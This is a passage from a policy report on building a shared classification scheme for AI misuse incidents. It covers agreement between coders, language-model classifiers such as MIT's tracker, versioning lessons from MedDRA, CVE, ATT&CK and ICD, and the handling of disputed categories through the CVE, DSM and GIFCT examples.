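A record should therefore let someone else check the coder's choice, most simply by keeping the reporter's own words beside the code. In an antidepressant trial described by Schroll and colleagues, coders had recorded suicidal tendencies in adolescents under "emotional lability", among other terms, and the published results called the drug generally well tolerated. The problem became known only after the US regulator and independent experts examined the cases. Two coders who had both learned to use "emotional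 lability" in this way would have agreed perfectly, so comparing their choices would not have revealed the problem.

Coders using GMF, the taxonomy of technical failures, save their reasons for each label along with passages from the source reports. Editors can change GMF's "known" and "potential" markings as evidence arrives. For the invented fraud, company A could enter "deceive people for gain (potential)" with a short extract from the letters, then change it to "known" when a bank reports a loss. The two coders who disagreed at the start might both accept this entry.

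Analysts can also use these labels to publish a range. If 300 incidents are known frauds and another 80 are potential ones, the total is between 300 and 380. Coders need rules for when to use each label, though, because a cautious coder may mark an incident as "potential" when a confident one would mark it as "known".

Another safeguard is to have a second coder classify each incident. The second coder must not see the first one's answers, since people tend to accept a plausible answer that is already on the form. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, CSET had two people classify every incident independently, followed by peer review and random quality checks before publication. CSET's codebook let coders answer "maybe" to many questions and instructed them not to record discrimination just because they expected it.

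This takes a lot of work. By 2024, CSET's classifications covered 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents, although CSET intended them partly as an illustration. It takes less work to give a second coder a random tenth of the records, as in *Getting the whole story*, plus every record in the rare but serious categories. For a shared scheme, some of the second coders should come from another company.

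### How the MIT tracker's classifier works

A language model can code thousands of incidents in the time a person needs for a few. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses one to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, described the original process, which had five main steps:

1. The software collects all the raw reports about an incident.
2. A language model summarises the incident, lists the reported harms, and assigns categories from MIT's domain and causal taxonomies.
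3. In a separate request, the model rates the severity of each kind of harm. It receives only a structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings.
4. The tool gives each incident a confidence rating based on whether the reports contained enough information.
5. The database stores the classifications with a short justification for each.

Rating severity separately is a sensible precaution. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) examined how language models score vulnerabilities from reports by outside researchers, who write their own statements of a flaw's impact. The models' errors ran in consistent directions. Such errors are worse for statistics than random ones, which partly cancel out when analysts add up many incidents. The MIT design also has a drawback, because the model cannot rate a harm in the third step if it missed that harm in the second.

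The stored justifications help people find mistakes, but they don't prove how the model reached its answer. In early spot checks, Mylius found that the model's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20% of incidents, and by much more for a few.

### Whether the classifier matches human experts

MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a page on the tracker's website, now makes the stronger claim that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The page describes the supporting article as forthcoming. The closest published evidence is the June 2026 pilot, in which the two experts classified ten incidents separately and then resolved their differences to produce consensus answers. MIT compared eight language models' classifications with those answers.

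With their original instructions, several models matched or exceeded the agreement between the two experts on severity, domain and cause. They did much worse on the EU AI Act's risk tiers, where four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on every taxonomy.

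That is promising, but the comparison favours the models. Suppose two experts agree on six incidents out of ten and settle the other four by discussion, adopting each expert's answer for two of them. Each expert's original answers then match the consensus on eight incidents. A model that matches the consensus on seven would beat the human baseline of six, even though both experts were closer to the consensus.

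The baseline for severity was low, at 0.31. MIT also developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may be smaller on new cases. It plans to hold back a separate set of incidents to check this. Only two of the original ten incidents came from the domain for malicious actors, so the pilot provides very little evidence about misuse.

Mengesha and colleagues made a fairer comparison by treating a language model as one more coder and comparing it with each person individually. On the question about self-driving cars, the model's overall average kappa with the human coders was 0.69, against 0.56 between the humans. On chatbots and self-harm, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. But the model did worse than the humans on one part of the task, deciding whether a self-driving incident involved the right kind of harm, where it scored 0.51 and they scored 0.80. The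 researchers call the test a "sanity-check" because it used one model, one run and at most four people per topic.

These studies suggest that a language model can do a useful first round of coding on public reports. They don't show that it can replace people in coding misuse incidents, where much of the evidence is in company records and the hardest question is what someone intended.

### Shared errors, new models and thin reports

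A majority vote among several models can catch mistakes if the models don't all make the same ones. If three models each get 10% of yes-or-no answers wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will still be wrong 10% of the time.

The evidence suggests that models share many errors. When Jafarikhah and colleagues tested six models on more than 31,000 vulnerabilities, the models tended to misclassify the same ones, and combining their answers helped only slightly. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a human reviewer overruled the models' consensus on 553 of 1,200 incidents. The project had only one human reviewer, though, and a second might have sided with the models on some of the 553.

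Changing the model can create a false trend. If an old model labels 300 of 500 incidents as fraud and its replacement labels 330 of the same 500, fraud appears to rise by 10%. The same model may also label an incident differently each time it runs. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, average consistency ranged from 69% to 94%, depending on the model. The scheme's managers should therefore record the model's name, version and instructions with each code. Before switching models, they could run both on a fixed set of incidents that people have already coded. They can decide separately whether to recode older records to keep statistics comparable.

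Some shared errors come from the reports themselves. Jafarikhah and colleagues partly blame vulnerability descriptions that lacked context or were worded ambiguously. Human coders have the same problem. Jiao and colleagues could not assign a category of individual harm to 112 of their 1,331 incidents because the public reports said too little.

Models may also remove uncertainty in the original report. Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to extract organisations' responses from news articles, then had a different model check 375 of the extracted statements. The second model rated 86.7% of them as faithful to the source. Most of the others had dropped the article's hedging or its attribution to a particular person or organisation. In misuse records, this error would turn "the police suspect a romance scam" into "a romance scam".

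More articles about an incident don't necessarily mean more evidence. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gives an event the most common label among the articles about it (*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). If two of three articles repeat the same news agency story, a mistake in that story can decide the label.

For these reasons, a model needs to be able to answer "not known". Mengesha and colleagues instructed theirs to prefer "indeterminate" to "false" when in doubt. People could then review the uncertain cases along with a random sample of the confident ones. The random sample is essential because a model may misread the invented fraud as an ordinary companion app with complete confidence, and so may every other model given the same letters.

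## Changing the categories without losing comparability over time

Suppose a shared scheme records 200 AI frauds one year and 300 the next. Any of three kinds of drift could explain the increase: criminals committed more fraud, the scheme's managers widened the fraud category, or coders began applying it more readily.

Changes to the categories are the easiest to trace, because someone decides on them and can write down the date. Coders' habits can also change, which is harder to notice. After a newspaper series on romance scams, for example, coders at company A might start labeling any batch of affectionate letters as fraud, even under the same rules. The managers could check for this by slipping the same 500 old incidents into the coders' work every year. If coders labeled 200 of them fraud the first time and 220 the next, the change in their habits alone would be raising the fraud count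 by 10%.

Freezing the categories would remove one kind of drift, but the scheme would gradually stop describing how people misuse AI. The older classification systems have all had to change, and they handle old records in different ways.

### MedDRA's half-yearly releases

MedDRA's maintainers publish a new English version every 1 March and 1 September, and translations two weeks later. Any user can request a change online, such as a new term, and medical reviewers decide whether to accept it. ICH's *What's New MedDRA Version 25.1* (2022) reports that the maintainers approved 871 of the 1,083 requests they processed for that version, rejected 210 and postponed two. The drug-safety newsletter RegIntelHub (2026) reports that they approved 1,042 of the 1,380 requests processed for version 29.0, released in March 2026.

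Users can look up past requests, including rejected ones, back to version 5.1. Each release comes with a report of what changed, and an online tool compares any two versions. Between releases, the maintainers post weekly lists of approved changes, so users can prepare.

The maintainers keep outdated, vague or misspelled terms but mark them "non-current". Software can then block these terms in new reports, while analysts can still find the old reports that contain them. In September 2022, 9,304 of the 85,668 lowest level terms, or about 11%, were non-current.

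Nearly all of MedDRA's growth happens at the bottom of its hierarchy. Over the three years to September 2025, the two lowest levels, called lowest level terms and preferred terms, each grew by about 6%. The next level up, high level terms, grew by only two terms, and the two levels above it gained none. Some releases, including the one in September 2022, are "simple change" versions, in which the maintainers alter only the two lowest levels. Even in version 29.0, a "complex change" version, they added just one high level term and merged another.

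A misuse scheme could likewise keep its few core answers fixed for several years and revise the optional detail every six months. Counts of "deceive people for gain" would then stay comparable while the list of scam types under it grew.

Small changes at the bottom of the hierarchy can still change the counts that analysts use. If the maintainers moved "Bruising of face" out of "Contusion" and made it its own preferred term, the count for "Contusion" would fall even if people had as many bruises as before. Standard queries change too, so the same query can return different cases after an upgrade. The maintainers approved 202 changes to the terms in existing queries for version 25.1, and RegIntelHub reports 255 for version 29.0.

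Organisations that exchange reports also need to upgrade together, or a company could send a regulator a code that the regulator's software doesn't recognise. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007, updated March 2026) tells the parties to coordinate the exact upgrade date. According to Perficient's *MedDRA Upgrades* (2017), a consultancy's blog post, a new version goes live on the first Monday two months after its release, so the September 2017 version went live on 6 November. For data from drug studies, FDA's *Electronic Study Data Submission; Data Standards; Support for Version Update* (2017) announced that the agency would support the most current version and stop supporting earlier ones.

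Upgrading a classification scheme affects old records as well as new ones. Veeva's drug-safety software automatically applies changes in the hierarchy to existing cases, so people need to recode only terms that have switched between current and non-current. Analysts can therefore count many years of reports under one version, but last year's published table may no longer match the database.

Researchers who use public data may have to do this conversion themselves. *An Updated Comprehensive Pharmacovigilance Study of Drug-Induced Breast Cancer* had to realign the terms in the FDA's reports with version 27.0 before counting anything. Managers of a misuse scheme should print the version number on every table and keep old versions available so that others can reproduce the figures.

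### Adding COVID-19 terms in a hurry

MedDRA 23.0 came out on 1 March 2020 without any terms for COVID-19, and the next version was six months away. O'Hare and colleagues, who work for MedDRA's maintainers, describe completing parts of the six-month release cycle in a few days. On 19 April the maintainers published an extra release with 68 new terms. They added 61 more in September, along with a standard query. Further batches followed up to March 2023, for topics such as long COVID and vaccine failure. *Pandemic preparedness in vaccine safety and regulation*, a 2026 editorial, calls the extra release unprecedented.

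Countries adopted the new terms at different times because their approval processes and readiness differed. For a while, a difference between two countries' COVID-19 counts could have come partly from when each installed the update.

The April release also kept the number 23.0, so a record marked "23.0" doesn't show whether its coder had the COVID-19 terms. A misuse scheme should give every release its own number, however small or urgent the change.

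A scheme for AI misuse will probably also need emergency additions, since a new tool can spread among criminals within weeks. The managers could issue a provisional code under an existing core answer, then decide at the next regular release whether to keep it. Tables should leave the years before a code existed blank, because readers would take a zero to mean that coders had looked for such cases and found none.

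### Why CVE leaves old records alone

The CVE Program forbids applying rule changes to identifiers already assigned or records already published. Its latest rules took effect on 25 August 2026, and flaws recorded before then keep their identifiers even if they would be counted differently under the new rules. The program's board must also give advance notice of changes and let participants comment.

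Keeping old CVE numbers when the counting rules change suits a system of identifiers. Software makers, security tools and customers all cite these numbers, and renumbering old flaws would break those links. But yearly totals may not be comparable, because a rule that splits flaws more finely will raise the count even if programmers make no more mistakes. This is acceptable for CVE because its main purpose is to name flaws.

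A shared misuse scheme has to name incidents and measure trends, so it should follow CVE for identifiers and MedDRA for categories. If the managers change the rule for what counts as one operation, they could keep existing identifiers and apply both rules to a sample of cases. Comparing the two counts would show how much of any later rise in operations came from the new rule.

### How MITRE restructured ATT&CK

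Small additions can eventually make a scheme's categories uneven in breadth. By 2020, some techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on computer networks, were much narrower than others. *Remapping Red Canary with ATT&CK sub-techniques*, by Donohue, Nickels and Graeber, describes this as a problem that grew as the catalogue expanded. The unevenness also made counts misleading, since one technique might cover a single method and another might cover many.

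MITRE divided its catalogue of attack techniques into two levels. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2020), the 266 techniques for attacks on organisations' networks became 156 techniques and 272 sub-techniques. MITRE published a trial version in March and ran it beside the official one for about three months so that users could comment and plan. The new version became official in July, and MITRE kept the old one online.

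MITRE also gave a reason for each new entry, such as "existing technique that became a sub-technique". These notes are a crosswalk between the old and new catalogues and show which old records can be converted by software.

| Change | Example from ATT&CK | Can software convert an old record? |
|---|---|---|
| Move | "PowerShell" became a sub-technique of "Command and Scripting Interpreter" | Yes |
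| Merge | "New Service" and "Modify Existing Service" became "Windows Service" | Yes, but the distinction disappears |
| Split | "Brute Force" gained sub-techniques such as "Password Guessing" and "Password Cracking" | Only to the broad technique |
| Removal | MITRE dropped "Commonly Used Port", which also described most harmless network traffic | No |

Splitting a category causes the most trouble. If an old record says only "Brute Force", someone has to reread the original report to find out whether the attacker guessed passwords or cracked them. If the scheme has two levels, however, analysts can keep counting "Brute Force" as before and start a separate count for each sub-technique.

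The change also made work for users. Donohue and colleagues' company, Red Canary, had to adapt its methods for detecting attacks and its library of security tests. In October 2020 MITRE released another version, with 177 techniques and 348 sub-techniques, and replaced a separate catalogue of attackers' preparations with two new tactics. MITRE publishes machine-readable logs of the changes between versions.

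A misuse scheme that starts with two levels may avoid a restructuring of this size. If it still needs one, a trial period like MITRE's would be worthwhile, especially if companies used that time to code real incidents under both versions.

### Measuring a change by double coding

A crosswalk shows which categories changed but not how many incidents moved between categories. Double coding, which means coding the same incidents under both versions of the scheme, can measure this.

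Health statisticians have long changed the categories for causes of death while keeping the data comparable over time. Coders classify deaths using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which has been revised roughly every ten years since 1900. In 1999 the United States moved from the ninth revision to the tenth. The number of categories rose from about 5,000 to about 8,000, and some rules for choosing the underlying cause of death changed.

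Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, measured the effect. They took 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, about 80% of that year's total, which already had ICD-9 codes, and coded them again under ICD-10. For each cause they calculated a comparability ratio:

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under the new version / deaths assigned to it under the old version

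Under ICD-9, 17,791 of the deaths were attributed to septicemia, or blood poisoning, compared with 21,258 under ICD-10, a ratio of 1.1949. The count for viral hepatitis fell from 1,346 to 1,123, a ratio of 0.8343. Both counts covered the same deaths, so the differences came from the classification and its rules. Even a ratio close to 1 can matter for a large category. The ratio for heart disease was 0.9858, but this meant 8,841 fewer deaths were attributed to it.

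Changing the coding rules can shift counts as much as adding new categories. Pneumonia often follows another illness, and ICD-10 widened the range of conditions that coders should treat as having led to it, so coders became much less likely to choose pneumonia as the underlying cause of death. Counts of misuse incidents by category would shift similarly if the scheme changed its rule for choosing an incident's primary activity.

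To compare years on either side of a change in categories, analysts multiply the old figure by the comparability ratio. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends this for comparing death rates in 1998 and 1999. The Wisconsin health department's *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* uses septicemia as an example. The adjusted figure for 1998 was 379 deaths, compared with 376 in 1999. Dividing 379 by the ratio gives an original count of about 318, so without the adjustment, septicemia deaths would have appeared to rise by about 18% in one year.

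### Double coding applied to fraud

Suppose companies record 500 misuse incidents in the last year of version 1 and then code all of them again under version 2.

| | Version 2: fraud | Version 2: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: fraud | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Version 1: other | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 250 | 250 | 500 |

Version 1 gives 200 frauds and version 2 gives 250, so the comparability ratio is 250/200, or 1.25. The next year, coders using only version 2 record 300 frauds. The published totals would show a rise from 200 to 300, or 50%. The fair comparison is between 250 and 300, a rise of 20%. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in 30 such comparisons, so the rise is probably real.

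The ratio gives only the net change. In this example, 70 incidents changed category, 60 in one direction and 10 in the other. Anderson and colleagues point out that a ratio of exactly 1.00 can hide moves that cancel out. Publishing the whole table would let readers see those moves.

Double coding only a sample saves work but makes the ratio much less precise. If the companies recoded a random 100 of the 500 incidents and found the same proportions, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would be roughly 1.08 to 1.45. The real rise in fraud could then be from about 4% to 39%, even before allowing for chance variation in the yearly counts. With only a few hundred incidents a year, recoding them all would be better.

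An overall ratio can also be wrong for part of the data. CDC warns that its ratios may not suit figures for particular ages, races or sexes, because these groups die of different things. Companies similarly record different mixes of incidents. Suppose a company with an image generator recorded 40 of the 200 frauds under version 1 and 74 of the 250 under version 2, perhaps because the new rules accept fake profile pictures as evidence. Its own ratio is 1.85. If analysts used the overall ratio of 1.25 instead, they would adjust its 40 frauds to 50. If the company recorded 74 frauds again the next year, they would report a 48% rise even though the number had not changed. Ratios also become less reliable for earlier years, when the mix of incidents may have been different.

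The same coders should apply both versions at about the same time. Suppose coders recorded the 200 frauds under version 1 during the year, but today's coders would find 210 using the same rules and 250 using version 2. The ratio of 1.25 (250/200) then combines a 5% increase from changes in coders' habits (210/200) with a 19% increase from the new categories (250/210). Managers should use the 19% figure to measure the effect of the new categories.

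### Agents, distillation and new kinds of harm

Attacks run by AI agents are an obvious candidate for a new category. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report, whose agents rebuilt its malware, was doing something quite different from a person asking a chatbot for help with code, but it was still breaking into computers. Suppose companies record 80 hacking cases each year, 30 of them run by agents. If a new version of the scheme moves those 30 to a separate category, hacking will seem to fall from 80 cases to 50 even though the number of attacks hasn't changed.

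A better option would be to add a fourth question to the core about who carried out the steps. The answers might be a person using AI for parts of the work, an agent under close direction, or an agent working mostly alone. The hacking count would stay at 80, and analysts could see how many of those cases involved agents. Older records should be marked "not asked" for this question, because "not known" would wrongly suggest that someone had looked for the answer.

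Any such category may also become less useful as technology changes. If agents become the normal way to use AI, nearly every hacking case will involve one, and the label will no longer separate unusual cases from routine ones. The managers might then need to record more detail, such as whether the agent chose its own targets.

Distillation is simpler to add because it fits under an existing core answer, "attack or copy an AI system". The managers could give it a detailed code without changing the core totals. Nobody would know how many older cases involved distillation until someone recoded them, but the broader count would remain comparable over time.

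Adding new kinds of harm to a scheme creates a different problem, because one incident can involve several kinds. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which rates the severity of each kind of harm, has expanded from 10 categories of harm to 13. Incidents coded on the old scale have no ratings for the three new categories. If analysts judge each incident by its highest rating, the new categories can only raise that rating, so newer incidents will tend to look more serious. Analysts can avoid this by using only the original 10 categories for long-term comparisons, provided those categories have kept their meaning, or by rating the old incidents on the new categories.

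### Recoding old records

Language models make it practical to apply version 2 to every incident since the scheme began, which would reduce the need for comparability ratios. The managers should have the same model apply version 1 as well, so that they can separate the effect of the new categories from the effect of the model. They should also keep the original codes beside the new ones, each with its version and date.

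But a model can recode only what companies have kept. If company A saved the code "deceive people for gain" and deleted the letters, no model can work out whether an agent wrote them. Summaries help, but someone writing one before agents were common might not have noted whether an agent was involved.

Keeping everything would also be a poor solution, because the files contain private conversations, including those of victims and of users a company banned by mistake. Companies could keep short factual summaries of most cases and full reports for a random sample, with strict limits on access. Whenever the categories changed, they could classify the sample under both the old and new categories and use the results to estimate a ratio for the rest. The sample would need to be fairly large, because a ratio from 100 incidents is imprecise.

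In the ICD study, the software rejected about 20% of the death records, more than 450,000, and staff had coded only 13,703 of them by hand when the results came out. The rejected records included rare causes of death, deaths in pregnancy or childbirth, and complications of surgery, so Anderson and colleagues had too little data to publish ratios for these. In a misuse archive, the strangest cases would probably be the hardest for software to recode and are also the most likely to need a new category, so people should review them first.

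The study also left out about 40,000 deaths whose certificates first listed the cause as pending or gave one that later proved wrong. Staff had corrected the final statistics but not the files the recoding software read. The same could happen to the invented fraud. If someone changes the status of M-0417 to "harm confirmed" but doesn't add the bank's report to the file, a model that recodes the case years later will have only the letters to work from and may change the status back to "harm unknown".

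## Handling categories that people dispute

People will object to some records however clear the rules are. Some objections are about facts. In the hypothetical fraud case, the group might contest its ban by telling company A that its staff wrote the letters by hand, and company A can settle this by checking its logs. Other objections are about which category fits. Everyone might agree on the facts, but a bank might think the case belongs under hacking because the group also stole passwords. A better coding rule can settle that kind of dispute.

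The group might also admit everything but argue that nobody should call this misuse, because invented lovers are legal entertainment in the country where it works. That dispute is about legitimacy, and neither the logs nor the coding rules can settle it because the two sides disagree about which standard to apply.

### How people contest a CVE record

CVE has a formal process for objections. CNAs answer to Roots, organisations that each supervise a group of them, and above the Roots are Top-Level Roots such as MITRE. In its first dispute policy, the CVE Program (2022) set out these steps:

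1. The person objecting sends written reasons, preferably with evidence, to the CNA responsible for the record.
2. The CNA confirms receipt within three business days and normally decides within five more.
3. If the CNA accepts the objection, it changes the record. Otherwise it notifies the person in writing that it will not.
4. A person who disagrees with the result can appeal to the Root and then to the Top-Level Root, which follow the same procedure.
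5. After that, the Council of Roots may take the case, and its decision is final. If it declines, the Top-Level Root's decision stands.

The program revised this policy in July 2025. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025), many participants had found the process opaque, "often feeling like a 'black box'".

A CNA can reject a published record if it concludes that no vulnerability exists, or that the identifier was a mistake or a duplicate. A record tagged DISPUTED stays published. Under the 2022 policy, a record got this tag if an objection to it was valid but the responsible CNA would not change it. Some records have carried the tag from the start because people agreed that a bug existed but not that it was a vulnerability. The current rules require an explanation with every tag, and members of the CVE Program who display the record must show both the tag and the explanation.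 The tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the program's podcast, We Speak CVE.

Tagging a record as disputed lets people use it before the dispute is settled. In a message to the CVE Board, Art (2017) proposed recording who disputed an entry, when and why, with a reason as short as "crash only". People who wanted to treat disputed entries differently could do so, and everyone else could use them as usual.

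### Why so few records carry the tag

Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted disputed records in January 2026 for runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026).

| Year in the identifier | Records | Tagged DISPUTED in January 2026 | Rejected after a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 17 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 82 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 18 |

The two groups of disputed records for 2025 total 138, about one record in 300. Most disputed records from 2023 and 2025 were not rejected, but 44% of those from 2024 were. CNAs rejected another 1,545 identifiers from 2025 before publishing anything under them, usually for administrative reasons.

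Beardsley suggests that most records may be sound, or that disputing one may take so much effort that few people bother. Some evidence suggests that the process is slow. In daniel.haxx.se's *a CVE dispute*, a maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer program, describes the project's first dispute as a CNA. MITRE contacted the project in February 2026, then asked for its reasons again in May and in June. It ruled in curl's favour on 24 June, more than four months after the dispute began. Members of the CVE Board (2026) agreed that coordinating by email among several organisations was inefficient and delayed decisions. This evidence doesn't show how many people gave up on a dispute or never tried to start one.

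The figures also leave out many disagreements. They include only tags and rejections, so they miss objections that led a CNA to correct its record and objections that failed. They also exclude the curl dispute, because it concerned a bug that never received an identifier. CNAs are also supposed to try to resolve disagreements before anyone starts the formal process. People have had less time to dispute the 2025 records than the older ones.

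A misuse scheme might also have a low overall dispute rate, because romance fraudsters seldom contest how their cases are classified. Governments accused of surveillance and companies accused of copying a rival's model would be much more likely to object. A low overall rate could therefore hide a high rate in some categories, so the scheme's managers should publish the rate for each category.

### Where the CVE process would fall short

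CVE's process works best when someone can check the facts, and a reviewer can often run the software to see whether an attack works. Outsiders can't see company A's logs, so a misuse scheme would need independent reviewers with confidential access to the evidence. If they found that a person had written the letters, they could reject company A's entry. If the evidence was inconclusive, they could tag the entry as disputed and publish it with both explanations.

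Even in some CVE disputes, both sides agree on the facts. In the curl case, they agreed that the program had mishandled certain web addresses beginning with a dot, and the project had already fixed the bug. They disagreed about whether an attack was plausible enough for the bug to count as a vulnerability. The maintainer argued that every CVE record makes work for security teams around the world, even when an attack is only a remote possibility. MITRE (2026) reports that such disputes are common when a software maker assigns identifiers only above some threshold of risk.

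The CVE Board discussed a similar case in January 2026. A software maker did not at first accept that an issue was a vulnerability, but in this case the CNA that had raised it published a record. Board members concluded that the program needed clearer policies as well as better technology to resolve such disputes.

Still, both sides in these cases accepted CVE's definition of a vulnerability and wanted secure software. A government that monitors protesters has no such common ground with them, so an appeal through several levels of reviewers would only replace one opinion with another.

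CVE's rule for doubtful cases doesn't suit misuse incidents well either. If a CNA cannot decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the issue. An unnecessary CVE record wastes some engineers' time, whereas recording a misuse incident unnecessarily could label an innocent person or a lawful organisation as an abuser.

### Removing a diagnosis from the psychiatric manual

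Psychiatrists have had to decide whether a category should exist. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM), its list of mental disorders. The first edition, in 1952, classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second, in 1968, as a "sexual deviation". *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) describes how the association removed homosexuality from the manual in 1973.

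Evidence against the diagnosis already existed. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared psychological test results from 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men. American psychiatrists mostly ignored such research. Gay activists disrupted the association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. The association then gave them places on its panels, where they described the stigma the diagnosis caused.

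Evidence alone could not decide whether homosexuality was a mental disorder, because many psychiatrists regarded heterosexuality as the healthy norm whether or not gay people were distressed. Robert Spitzer, who chaired a subcommittee on the issue, proposed that a mental disorder must regularly cause distress or impair a person's social functioning, a test that homosexuality did not meet. According to *The removal of Pluto from the class of planets* (Zachar and Kendler, 2012), Spitzer also argued that if falling short of an ideal made something a disorder, the diagnostic manual would have to include racism and religious fanaticism.

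The association's Board of Trustees voted to remove the diagnosis in December 1973. Opponents forced a referendum, in which 58% of the 10,000 members who voted supported the board. Opponents later objected that only a quarter of eligible members had voted.

As a compromise, the decision also created a diagnosis for people who were distressed by their attraction to the same sex and wanted to change it. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height were ill too. The association dropped the last version of this diagnosis in 1987.

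Spitzer's test is the most useful part of this history for a misuse scheme. Zachar and Kendler observe that once psychiatrists accepted the test and the evidence, they could agree to remove the diagnosis while still disagreeing about whether variation in sexual orientation was desirable. The test favoured one side, since it made suffering and impairment matter more than departure from a norm, but it gave people with different values a question they could answer the same way.

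Zachar and Kendler compare the psychiatrists' decision with astronomers' 2006 vote that Pluto was not a planet. An earlier working group had split evenly, with seven members for keeping Pluto, seven against and seven for a compromise. In both fields, the losers mainly objected that the wrong group of experts had been given the authority to decide. Zachar and Kendler conclude that a scientific community should leave a disagreement open if it can. If it cannot, well-informed experts should consult widely and then decide through a process that others see as fair.

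Psychiatrists could not easily leave the question open, partly because insurers needed diagnostic codes to process claims. A misuse scheme can often leave it open, because researchers can publish one total that includes contested cases and another that excludes them. But a regulator deciding whether a company has broken a reporting law needs a single answer.

### Sharing terrorist content without a shared definition

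Technology companies faced a dispute over legitimacy when they tried to remove terrorist material together. Several of them set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which runs a database of hashes. These are numerical fingerprints of images and videos that let one company find copies of material another has removed. Because there was no internationally agreed definition of terrorism, the founders limited the database in 2017 to material from groups on a UN Security Council sanctions list (GIFCT, 2021). In practice this meant mostly al-Qaeda, the Taliban and Islamic State.

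The list gave competing companies a rule they could all apply, but it had serious gaps. The database left out the manifestos of the far-right attackers in Oslo, Christchurch and El Paso, partly because none of the attackers belonged to a listed group and partly because the database could not yet handle PDFs. A human rights assessment found that many of the people GIFCT worked with saw the narrow scope as part of a wider bias in counterterrorism work, which concentrated on Islamist extremists and neglected white supremacists.

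GIFCT's academic arm, GNET (2021), published an argument that the database could be biased even if the UN list was not. A group has to do more than commit terrorist acts to attract international sanctions, so sanctioned groups may not be typical of all terrorists.

After the Christchurch attack in 2019, GIFCT widened the database to include attackers' own footage of certain attacks. After its 2021 review, it added manifestos and branded propaganda. The expansion also drew criticism from Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, who called for more transparency and accountability because the change would affect what people could post (Culliford, 2021).

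GIFCT still has no single definition of terrorism or violent extremism. GIFCT's *Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism* compares 82 official definitions and explains that the database's labels can refer to a listed group, a particular attack or a type of behaviour, such as recruitment.

Labels for behaviour also require judgement. In July 2021, material that glorified terrorist acts made up 77.2% of the database, while imminent threats made up 0.1%. The UN list determined which groups' material could be included, but someone still had to decide whether a video "condones" an attack. Members can therefore record whether they agree that a hash relates to terrorism, and each applies its own policy to any matches.

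### Leaving out, voting or recording several opinions

Four kinds of case are likely to cause similar trouble for a misuse scheme:

- Police may use AI to monitor people in ways that are legal in their own country.
- Political campaigners may use it to persuade voters.
- Security researchers may attack a model to find its weaknesses.
- A company may copy a rival's model by distillation.

If the managers left out every case whose legitimacy someone disputes, the scheme would stay uncontroversial, but governments could remove their own surveillance from the statistics by objecting to each record. The resulting gaps could be as misleading as those in GIFCT's original database.

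It makes sense to leave out cases that fall outside the definition of misuse. A researcher who attacks a model with the company's permission and harms nobody has broken no rules. Campaigners who use a chatbot to draft leaflets under their party's own name haven't committed misuse either, unless the company's terms forbid it or the leaflets do harm.

The scheme's members could instead vote on each contested category. A vote produces one answer, but many of the voters would have a stake in it. AI companies are the alleged victims of distillation, and governments carry out surveillance themselves. Votes could also disrupt the statistics. If members narrowly voted to drop distillation one year and restore it the next, the incident total would fall and then rise even if companies copied one another's models as much as before. It would be better to save votes for general rules that need a single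 answer.

Another option is for several organisations to publish parallel judgements, each recording whether it considers a case misuse and why. In October 2025 members of the CVE Board (2025) discussed a similar choice for records that stay permanently disputed. Some suggested that a group with varied perspectives should make a final decision, while others preferred to show both views and let users decide how to respond in their own circumstances.

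Parallel judgements preserve information that a vote would discard, but most organisations would have time to assess only the best-known cases. Readers might mistake their silence on the rest for agreement. A government might also attach the same objection to every record about its police. The scheme could limit such objections by accepting only signed statements that give reasons specific to the case.

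### Recording the act and the rule separately

A better starting point is to describe the act in one field and record whose rule it broke in another. The rule might be a law where the person acted, a law where the victims live, an AI company's terms or the rules of another organisation, such as a dating site. People who disagree about whether an act was wrong may still agree on both entries. All the cases in this table are invented.

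| Case | What the person did | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|
| The dating fraud | Deceive people for gain | Fraud laws where the victims live; the terms of companies A and B and of the dating sites |
| Police use a chatbot to compile files on protesters, as their own law allows | Track or profile people | The AI company's terms |
| A political party invents local residents to praise its candidate | Run a covert influence campaign | The social network's terms and, in some countries, election law |
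| A researcher jailbreaks a model without permission and reports the method | Attack or copy an AI system | The AI company's terms |
| A company secretly trains its model on a rival's outputs | Attack or copy an AI system | The rival's terms and possibly the law, depending on the country |

A police officer and a protester could both accept the second row without changes, even if the officer added that the surveillance was legal and the protester argued that it should have been illegal.

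Each entry should also state who decided that the act broke the rule. A company's finding that someone broke its own terms is weaker than a court's conviction for fraud. This matters especially for distillation, because the company that reports it usually also wrote the rule and claims to be the victim.

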